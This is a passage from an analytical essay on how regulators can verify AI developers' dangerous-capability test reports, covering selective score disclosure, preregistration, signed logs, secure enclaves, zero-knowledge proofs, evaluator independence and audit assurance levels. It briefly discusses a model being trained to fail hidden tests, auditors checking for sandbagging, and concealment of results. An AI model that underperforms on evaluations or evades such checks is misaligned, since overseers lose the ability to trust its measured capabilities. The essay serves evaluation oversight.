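The study covers only chemistry and biology, and all three graders had helped write the standard. The reports came out before the standard existed, so the companies couldn't have followed it. Reed and colleagues thought reports were generally becoming more detailed.

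Nobody seems to have published STREAM grades for a 2026 report, and broader safety ratings are only a rough substitute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts reviewed evidence up to June 3, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades also cover outside testing and rewards for finding flaws, so they don't show which facts a report leaves out.

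*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the index added indicators and companies in 2025. It also found that companies tended to publish their risk evaluations but were less open about their methods. Reed and colleagues had found much the same.

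OpenAI gave a threshold for each of the four biology tests it relied on to rate GPT-6 Astra below Critical, so readers can see roughly what results would have changed the rating, which they couldn't do for o3. OpenAI still gave no threshold for the research-debugging test.

### When the results don't support the conclusion

A developer can publish many scores without explaining how they support its conclusion. In June 2025, critics argued that the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly failed to support the companies' claims that their models weren't too dangerous. The scores often looked high, and the companies rarely explained why those scores were reassuring.

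The critics' clearest case was o3. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as nearly saturated, meaning that scores were getting too close to the maximum to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to but below its High threshold. It didn't explain what o3 couldn't yet do or what score would have met the threshold.

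OpenAI could reply that written tests exaggerate how much a model helps a novice. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives this some support, since novices with access to o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without. But the results came too late for OpenAI to have relied on them.

In a more general defence, Reed and colleagues argue that the science is young and that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. The critics also accepted that some of the companies' unexplained choices might be justified. I think these replies make it plausible that OpenAI was right about o3, but it should still show its reasoning. Reed and colleagues agree that a company can publish what kind of evidence would raise its estimate of the risk without promising to follow a formula.

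### Results with and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish results both from tests with the safeguards off, which measure what a model can do, and from tests with them on, which measure what a user can get out of it. They found that most companies published only one kind of result.

They illustrated the point with four models that are now old. First they measured each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, using questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the model complied:

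| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A regulator couldn't tell GPT-4o from o1 by their knowledge scores alone, or o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro by their compliance rates alone, although o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini if someone stole its weights or got round its refusals. Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they stress are arbitrary, and GPT-4o exceeded both. They needed the mild questions because they had no access to versions without safeguards.

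In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusal rates for dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100% across 52 models. Every model with public weights refused less than half of these questions. A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on could therefore get almost any score, depending on how cautious it has made the model.

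The tests of OpenAI's recent models show how to keep the two results separate. GPT-5.5 without the external filter outscored every human expert on the fixed question sets in SecureBio's tests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol without those outer safeguards sometimes gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of how different mutations might affect a virus's pandemic potential. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately after OpenAI released the model to a limited group.

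A developer's claim that its model falls below a dangerous-capability threshold should still rest on what the model can do without safeguards, but removing safeguards can make a model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemistry and biology tests with its safeguards than without them. A regulator should therefore ask for results with and without safeguards on the same test, and treat the higher one as the better measure of ability.

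### Publishing the lowest of several scores

Even an accurate, fully described score can mislead if the developer chose it from several. Suppose the danger threshold is 50% and a model's true success rate is exactly 50%. On one test of 50 questions, it has about a 16% chance of scoring under 43%. If the developer runs five such tests, each with new questions, the chance of at least one score under 43% is:

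*1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ = 0.58*

A developer with a dangerous model has a better than even chance of getting a score it can publish as reassuring, and everything it writes about that score could be true.

The effect on the regulator's estimate is easiest to see by comparing this model with a safe one whose true rate is 40%:

| Tests run | Chance the dangerous model scores under 43% at least once | Chance the safe model does | Number by which the published score divides the odds of danger |
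|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 67% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 30% | 89% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 58% | Over 99% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 83% | Over 99% | 1.2 |

The published sentence would be the same in every row, so a regulator that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't tell which row applies. If the developer instead published all five scores and their average was under 43%, the regulator could divide the odds of danger by about 60. The developer already has this much stronger evidence, but most of it is lost if the developer withholds four of the scores.

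The 58% figure assumes that the five tests are independent. A developer that repeats the same 50 questions will usually see less variation between scores, so a lucky score is less likely. But it can also choose between versions of the model, harnesses, scoring rules and tests of the same ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tested many variants of a model to get a good score on popular benchmarks, and worry that something similar could happen with safety tests.

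Developers can also be selective about caveats. The June 2025 critics complained that Anthropic reported its new models as below the threshold on a set of biology tests without repeating an earlier warning about those tests. In its previous report, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had described them as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger.

A regulator could make developers publish their highest score, as Anthropic did when it counted the best result from several snapshots of Opus 4.5. That is much safer than letting them choose which score to publish, but it can cause false alarms. In five independent tests, the safe model above would have about a 40% chance of scoring 50% or more at least once. A developer might then run fewer tests to avoid a false alarm. It is better for the regulator to see every score and do the arithmetic itself.

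### Registering the plan in advance

Medical researchers and social scientists deal with selective reporting by registering a study before they run it. An AI developer could do the same by recording the test, the model version, the threshold, the number of runs and the scoring rules. It should also record how it will treat refusals, cheating and broken tasks.

A regulator that knows how many tests the developer ran can adjust the margin it requires. With 50 questions and a threshold of 50%, the highest passing score is 36% if the developer ran one test and 32% if it reports the lowest score from five.

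To get full credit under STREAM for explaining what would have changed its conclusion, a developer must also state whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tells the British and American government institutes, before testing, that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five things happen. These include scores above the average human expert on two benchmarks and an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in novices' performance. The developer may change its mind later, but it has to acknowledge the change.

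A plan may contain details that the developer can't publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, mentions publishing a hash of a confidential plan. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and even a tiny edit changes it. The developer publishes the hash before the test and shows the plan to the regulator afterwards. The regulator then recalculates the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the plan.

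A dishonest developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that suited the result. The regulator can prevent this by numbering every registration and requiring a result for each, including abandoned tests. It is harder to stop a developer from running the test in secret before registering it. Registering before the first test of any version of the model would help, but the regulator would still need access to the developer's records to be confident there were no earlier runs. *Evaluation Cards* includes a question on whether the evaluator ran the test on previous versions of the model and didn't report it.

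Registration could also discourage good elicitation if a developer had to ignore a better prompt because it wasn't in the plan. The plan could therefore allow any change that gives the model more help, as long as the developer reports the scores before and after. Changes that could lower the score, such as reclassifying successes as cheating, would need a rule set in advance or a published explanation.

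### Why silence isn't always bad news

It may seem that a regulator doesn't need disclosure rules at all, because it can assume the worst about anything a developer leaves out. Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, worked out the logic of this in separate papers in 1981. Grossman wrote about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their products, and Milgrom about how people should interpret good and bad news. Applied to a dangerous-capability test, the argument has four premises:

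1. The developer has a result, and the regulator knows that it has one.
2. The developer can stay silent but can't lie.
3. Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
4. The regulator draws the right conclusion from silence.

Suppose five developers have models that score 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on a test where lower is safer. If all of them stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 30%, for each. The developers at 10% and 20% publish because their scores are better than that. The average of the remaining three is 40%, so the developer at 30% publishes as well. The average of the last two is 45%, so the developer at 40% also publishes. Only the developer at 50% is left, and the regulator can work out its score from its silence.

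If this argument held in practice, competition would lead developers to disclose every result without any law. Its premise that developers can't lie depends on technical proof of results and on penalties for misreporting. The other three premises also fail to some extent.

Outsiders usually don't know which tests a developer has run, so they can't distinguish a developer that withheld a bad result from one that never ran the test. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, half have models that would score above the danger threshold on an accurate test. Sixty developers run it, and the 30 with low scores publish. The 30 with high scores stay silent, as do the 40 that never ran the test. Half of those 40 also have dangerous models, so 50 of the 70 silent developers do, or about 71%. If the regulator knew that everyone had run the test, it could be certain that every silent developer had a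 dangerous model.

McCaslin and colleagues cite a similar case in the drug industry, where Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Doctors and patients didn't know the data was missing, so they could hardly draw conclusions from its absence.

Disclosure also takes staff time, may help competitors, and can give useful information to people who want to build weapons. A developer that stays silent about a biology test may have a bad result or a legitimate security concern, and the regulator can't easily tell which.

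Finally, many readers don't treat an omitted result as a bad sign. A customer who sees ten low scores in a model report is unlikely to ask about an eleventh test. Regulators should be better at noticing omissions, but a small team with a long report and a short deadline may also miss them.

A regulator can make a developer's silence more informative in three ways. It can publish a list of tests that every large developer must run, so that a missing result is obvious. It can accept sensitive details in confidence, which removes much of the excuse for withholding them. It can also announce that it will treat any missing result as a score above the threshold, so that the penalty for silence doesn't depend on an official noticing something odd.

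### What to publish and what to send to the regulator

Some details of weapons-related tests shouldn't be public. A set of questions about making a pathogen, with model answers, could serve as a guide to making one. Even without the answers, a question may draw attention to a method that few people know about. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because they may end up in the training data of later models.

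McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers remove such details from the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then writes a statement for the report. A developer that does this loses no marks under STREAM, but it has to name the information it shared.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing some of this information more widely. Only governments would receive details of how developers train their models, including models still in training. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to share its own information to receive anyone else's. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so it isn't surprising that the proposal keeps commercially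 sensitive material from competitors.

I would combine the two approaches roughly as follows:

| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Scores, thresholds, uncertainty, refusals, and the number of questions and runs | The public |
| Model version, safeguards and computing budget | The public |
| The registered plan | The regulator before the test, and the public afterwards with hazardous details removed |
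| One typical question and answer | The public, with hazardous details removed |
| Full questions and answers on weapons | The regulator and approved experts |
| Methods for getting past safeguards | The regulator and approved experts |
| Transcripts and abandoned runs | The regulator |
| Training methods and unreleased models | The regulator |

The first two rows are public because facts such as a test having 60 questions or a threshold of 80% are of almost no use to someone building a weapon. A developer could still ask for an exception, but it should have to explain the specific harm disclosure would cause. OpenAI's list of what evaluators should report is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Unless someone checks those concerns, a developer could use them to justify almost any omission.

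Developers would probably share more with a regulator in confidence, but some of what they disclose should be public because outsiders find mistakes that officials miss. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts only because Google DeepMind had published its scores and other researchers had published theirs.

The outside body should also state what it checked and found, because "We have reviewed the evaluation" gives the public very little information. It could confirm, for example, that officials read all 60 questions, agreed that the questions matched the public description, and saw the results of every registered run. If the officials saw only a sample, they should give its size.

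Kolt and colleagues list information security first among the things a government recipient needs, followed by technical competence, the capacity to act and independence. A regulator that holds every developer's test questions about weapons is an attractive target for spies. It may be safer for officials to read the most dangerous questions at the developer's offices and keep only hashes, which would be enough to confirm later that the developer hadn't changed the test.

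## Proving that the named model produced the reported score

A developer can disclose everything a regulator asks for and still report a false score. It may have tested a different version of the model, altered some transcripts or added up the results wrongly, whether by accident or on purpose. A regulator can check these things without judging whether the test was any good.

In the earlier worked example, a dangerous model had a 5% chance of escaping detection through misstatement. Perfect proof that the score was authentic would lower the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 8.4% to 7.7%. If the regulator distrusted the developer and put that chance of misstatement at 30%, its estimate would start at 12.1%, and the same proof would lower it by much more. It therefore makes sense to try the cheap methods first.

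### Fingerprints and signed logs

The easiest method is to publish hashes, short fingerprints that a developer can also use to register a confidential plan. The developer calculates one hash from the weights file and another from the test questions, settings and scoring code, and publishes both with the score. OpenAI sent SecureBio two variants under the name GPT-6.2 Astra, and hashes of their weights and settings would have distinguished them.

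Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025) suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier for the same purpose. They point out that developers may have a commercial reason to blur the differences between versions, because the version that does best in an outside test may not be the one that sells best. A hash is harder to abuse than an arbitrary identifier because anyone with the file can recalculate it.

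However, a hash doesn't prove that the developer ran the named model. A signed log helps. During the test, software records every prompt, answer, tool call and setting, and each entry includes a hash of the one before. If the developer signs the final hash and sends it to the regulator that day, it can't later edit or delete an entry without the regulator noticing. The developer could still have faked the whole log from the start, and the regulator would have to re-run part of the test to find out.

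### Re-running a random sample

The developer should keep full transcripts and send the regulator a hash of them before the regulator chooses which ones to check. Otherwise, the developer could alter only the transcripts that the regulator won't check.

Suppose the developer altered 5% of the transcripts. Each one drawn at random has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 60 draws include at least one altered transcript is:

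*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95*

Larger lies are easier to catch because they require altering more results. On a 200-question test, a developer whose model scored 52% would have to change 24 successes into failures to report 40%. A random sample of 24 transcripts would include at least one of the altered ones more than 95% of the time.

But a developer whose model scored just above the highest passing score may need to alter only one transcript. With a limit of 43.5%, for example, a model that solved 88 of the 200 questions needs one fewer success to pass. A random sample of 60 transcripts has a 30% chance of including the altered one. Since a developer that wants a low score will turn successes into failures, the regulator can raise that chance to 53% by drawing all 60 from the 113 reported failures.

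The regulator also has to be able to recognise an altered transcript. A re-run may differ from an unaltered transcript, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that tiny rounding differences depend on how the hardware groups and orders its calculations, and that one changed token can alter everything after it. The regulator can instead repeat each sampled question several times. If the log records a failure but the model succeeds in nine out of ten re-runs, the regulator has reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

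More precise checks compare the numerical traces of the two runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that these checks work well only when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. Inspectors would probably have to work on the developer's own machines, after confirming the hash of the weights loaded there. Cost is less of an obstacle, since AISI's hacking runs average about $10 each and 60 re-runs at that price would cost about $600.

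### Running the test inside secure hardware

A regulator that can't get this access could ask for attestation, which is technical proof that a stated program ran on a stated model and gave a stated output. One way to produce this proof is to run the program in a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a record of the software it is running.

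Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test AI models with such hardware:

1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a record of the key and a hash of the software.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the software they expected.
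4. The developer encrypts its weights, the evaluator encrypts its test, and both send them to the enclave, which alone can decrypt them.
5. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.
6. When the developer later serves the model from an enclave, the enclave hashes the weights again and shuts down if they don't match the tested ones.

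Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights. The enclave used ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. The team expected secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

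The enclave's memory was also too small for the full model, so the test used a compressed version. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the full model scored 58.9% on a GPU with slightly different settings. A regulator shouldn't accept an attested score for a compressed model as evidence about the full one, because the compressed model may be less capable.

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) called for urgent pilots of its higher assurance levels for audits, but described enclaves as still too inefficient for frontier models. By November, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, had tested Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with a secure NVIDIA H100 GPU. They cite NVIDIA's figure of under 5% for the computing overhead and didn't measure it themselves. The legal agreements and code reviews took more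 effort than the computing.

This model ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs working together, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to secure clusters.

An enclave also requires trust in its manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to fake a result. But in their pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its service signed and verified the attestation. A regulator checking a claim by Google would want another company to run the machine and verify the chip's signature.

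Researchers have also found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from different makers, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But a flaw in any one of them could leak the model's weights and the test questions.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full demonstration of such proofs for the test scores of many kinds of AI model.

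The developer first converts the model into a long list of arithmetic rules that connect its weights, a question and an answer. It then runs the test as usual and, for each answer, produces a proof that a model whose weights have the published hash gives that answer to that question. It bundles these proofs, or produces one more proof that the answers add up to the reported score. Anyone can check the result without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

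These proofs were slow at first. South and colleagues needed a separate proof for every token, and each proof took 46 minutes for a language model with 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system called zkLLM, and Solberg built one called Sable. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The figures come from different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so they show only the rough pace of progress:

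| Proof system | Model | Parameters | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run of the model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |

A proof in Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it may be affordable for a short test. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, a test as long as OpenAI's virology test (322 questions) would cost about $21 and take around eight hours on one GPU, assuming 4,096 tokens per question.

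Proving a hacking attempt that used 50 million tokens would cost about $780 and take 13 days. That estimate is optimistic, because the cost per token rises with the length of the text and Solberg tested nothing longer than 16,384 tokens. The proof would also have to cover the tools and the target network, not just the model. South and colleagues found a similar difficulty with a coding test, where a fully private proof must show that the model's code ran correctly.

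Another problem is that most of these systems prove results for a slightly different model. AI models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, which is awkward to prove, so Sable converts the model to whole numbers. The converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Two newer models, once converted, scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. A regulator could allow for the difference by requiring a slightly wider margin below the danger threshold, or by asking the developer to serve the converted model.

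It also matters whether a system proves that the model's reply is complete. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that FlashProve accepts a reply that has been cut short as valid. A developer that wanted a low score could therefore stop the model just before it gave the right answer. Sable checks where the reply should end, but its proofs leak information about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

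Checking only part of the computation takes much less work. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI* took 5.8 milliseconds to record a commitment to the whole computation, after which the developer reveals only randomly chosen parts. Song's FlashProve-Next also checks only a sample, and it works with a model's normal arithmetic. But with its default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens it generated and still pass. That may be enough for customers who suspect that a company has switched them to a cheaper model, but it isn't enough for a test score, since changing one token can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

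### Protecting the weights and the questions together

Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem" between developers and outside evaluators. Developers won't hand over weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that a thief could misuse. Evaluators don't want to hand over their questions either, because the questions could leak. But evaluators usually test a model through the developer's servers, so they have to trust the developer not to record the questions.

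Leaked questions usually raise scores, but a developer that knew the questions could also train its model to fail them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test.

Secure enclaves can protect both sides, because neither can read what the other has encrypted. But one side's code could still secretly send out the other's data. In Trask and colleagues' method, each side shows the other its code but may black out sensitive parts. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't transmit anything, and the test starts once both sides agree.

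A 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot used a commercial model and prompts that had never been given to any model, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. It didn't fully meet its own standard, because AVERI, the auditing institute involved, couldn't inspect all of Google's proprietary code. Rewriting the code to allow this would have taken too much work, and AVERI knowingly accepted the arrangement.

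AVERI's staff could decrypt and read the model's answers. A regulator should insist on this access, because an evaluator who received only a total score, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, could not find refusals, cheating or broken tasks. Zero-knowledge proofs of the kind South and colleagues introduced hide the weights from the evaluator but do not hide the questions from the developer, who needs them to produce the proofs.

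Secrecy can also cause an evaluation to miss concerning behaviour. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. The evaluator could give the developer similar practice questions to help it prepare the model and harness, and keep the real ones secret. It would be simpler to have a neutral intermediary see both the weights and the questions, though Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up that much control. A government institute with good security could act as the intermediary without any new technology.

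### What an authentic score leaves open

Attestation can show that the developer tested the named model and reported the correct number, but South and colleagues say that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, an enclave will sign a score from a test that stopped the model after far too few tokens.

Attestation alone can't prevent selective disclosure. A regulator could require the enclave to log the start of every test, but the developer could still run practice tests outside it. Even if attestation and complete logging ruled out both misstatement and selective disclosure, the estimate in the worked example would be 5.9%, still too high for the regulator to approve the model.

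### When a change should void the result

An attested score applies to one set of weights under one set of conditions, but developers keep updating their models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page from the research group FAR.AI, says attesting a model's everyday answers would show whether it is still the version evaluators tested or a modified one for which the results are "no longer valid". That doesn't mean every modification should void a result. A hash of the weights changes just as completely after a trivial correction as after a month of training, so it shows that the model changed but not whether the change matters.

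When a developer claims that its model scored below a danger threshold, the regulator is mainly concerned with changes that might make the model more capable. Song lists many ways a company might secretly save money, such as compressing the model, shortening its memory or giving it less time to reason. These cheat customers but usually make the model weaker. The regulator should worry more about a developer that tests a model with a small reasoning budget and sells it with a large one.

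A regulator could use rules like these:

| Change after the test | What happens to the below-threshold result |
|---|---|
| Further training that could add ability | Void until the developer repeats the full test |
| Training only to make the model refuse more | Stands if a re-run of a random sample shows no gain in ability |
| Compression to save computing | Stands if a re-run of a random sample shows no gain in ability |
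| Better harness, new tools or a larger token budget | Covers only the old conditions, so the developer must test the new ones |
| Stricter external filters | Stands, because the test measured ability without filters |

The regulator should compare each new version with the fully tested version, not with the previous update. Otherwise, ten updates that each add one percentage point could raise the score by ten points without any of them triggering a new test.

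The rules work only if the regulator knows about the changes. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that outsiders would find it very hard to detect hidden changes a company makes while its model is answering users. For a model with public weights, anyone can check the hash of the released file. For other models, inspectors could make unannounced checks of the hash on the developer's servers, or the developer could serve the model from enclaves.

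South and colleagues propose random challenges, in which a user or auditor picks an answer and the developer has to prove that the tested model produced it. If a developer used a different model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. The developer would need to make a new cryptographic commitment to the weights after every update. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), each commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 14 to 16 hours at the same rate.

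## Who runs or checks the evaluation

Even if a developer can prove that a score is genuine, it may have chosen the test, the token budget and the threshold. Regulators therefore often want somebody else to run or check the evaluation. People tend to call any outside evaluator "independent", even if it depends on the developer in some respects. For example, an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to publish.

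### Five parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who holds each of five powers:

- Choosing the evaluator: a developer that picks its own evaluator can avoid strict ones, and an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient.
- Paying: an evaluator that lives on a developer's fees loses income when it loses the client.
- Setting the test: whoever picks the questions, harness and budget can move the score before the test starts.
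- Controlling access: an evaluator can't find a danger in a model version or transcript that it never sees.
- Blocking publication: a finding that never leaves the company can't change a regulator's estimate.

The table shows who usually holds these powers in six arrangements, though contracts vary:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the test | Who controls access | Who can block publication |
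|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Paid contractor | Developer | Developer | Both, by contract | Developer | Usually the developer |
| Non-profit under a confidentiality agreement | Developer, if the non-profit agrees | Donors | Non-profit | Developer | Developer, at least in part |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Developer, if the evaluator agrees | Donors or the developer | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Developer | Depends on the agreement |
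| Government institute | Government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Institute | Developer | Depends on the agreement |
| Regulator itself | The law | Taxpayers or a levy | Regulator | Regulator, if the law allows | Regulator, within secrecy laws |

The developer controls access in every arrangement except the last. Even government institutes mostly rely on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary, so either side could presumably end them.

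Outside evaluators usually have more freedom over the test. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent lab work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods.

Some evaluators have more than one financial tie to the developer they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's staff may do excellent work, but a harsh report could cost the firm far more than the evaluation fee.

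METR avoids this problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and tokens, according to its *Featured Research* page. Free tokens are a real benefit because some tests need tens of millions per attempt.

Independence also doesn't make an evaluator competent. An evaluator that holds all five powers can still use a poor harness.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

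METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to judge. METR took no payment and used its own tasks. OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning.

METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it reports that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything based only on information that is now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

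METR judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were confidential and had suggested that Sol met the threshold, OpenAI would have had the right to stop METR from publishing a conclusion based on them.

Even so, a developer's right to block publication does little to weaken the favourable reports that are published. In the earlier worked example, 830 models had favourable reports from their developers, 70 of those models were dangerous, and an outside check caught 80% of the dangerous ones. If developers blocked every adverse finding, a model with a published pass would still have only a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, because blocking removes only the failures.

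When developers can block reports, the regulator learns less from a missing one. Suppose developers commission checks on half of the 830 models, and the regulator doesn't know which half. The evaluators find 28 dangerous models, and the developers block all 28 reports. The regulator then sees 443 models with no published check, about 14% of them dangerous. It can't tell the 28 that evaluators found dangerous from the 415 that nobody checked. A public notice at the start of every check would solve this with little effort, because a missing report would then be a sign of danger.

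A more serious risk is that an evaluator softens its findings to get them approved or to be invited back. If evaluators turned half of their adverse findings into favourable ones, the check in the worked example would catch only 40% of the dangerous models. A model that passed would have a 5.2% chance of being dangerous, which is above the regulator's 5% limit, so the regulator could not rely on a pass.

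METR denies that anything like this happened. It also published the terms that make readers suspicious, which an evaluator anxious to please OpenAI would be unlikely to do. A regulator can reasonably trust METR's measurements but should put less weight on the absence of worse findings, because OpenAI could have suppressed some.

### Four levels of assurance

A regulator also needs to know what an evaluator took on trust. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit:

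| Level | Length and access | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
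| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and relevant messages | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; verified hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

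At AAL-1, auditors might report finding no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. They would probably miss an ability that requires sophisticated elicitation, and they couldn't detect deliberate concealment. The proposal counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

AAL-2 is much more useful for checking a below-threshold claim. Auditors re-run a sample of the developer's evaluations, look for sandbagging, and confirm that the audited model is the one the developer has deployed. They can catch a developer that published only its best results. They would still miss a sophisticated fraud, or a problem in something they didn't sample.

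The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to deal with deception, and neither was feasible when the proposal came out. AAL-3 requires records of computing use that a company can't fake, as well as automated systems that detect undisclosed training. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure, and auditors would destroy some chips to check that nobody had altered them. The technology is still far from ready, since secure enclaves can't yet handle the largest models.

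The organisations needed for AAL-3 audits aren't ready. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors on multiyear contracts, funded by someone other than the company they audit. The proposal calls for a new accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors. Its target dates for the top levels depended on significant investment starting soon.

These levels apply to whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. Auditors might correctly find that a company's flagship model is safe while a riskier version runs inside the company. A regulator should therefore not treat a good audit of the claim that one model is below a capability threshold as evidence about the developer's other models.

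The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this sort of work and might benefit from demand for it. The contributors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

### Levels of access

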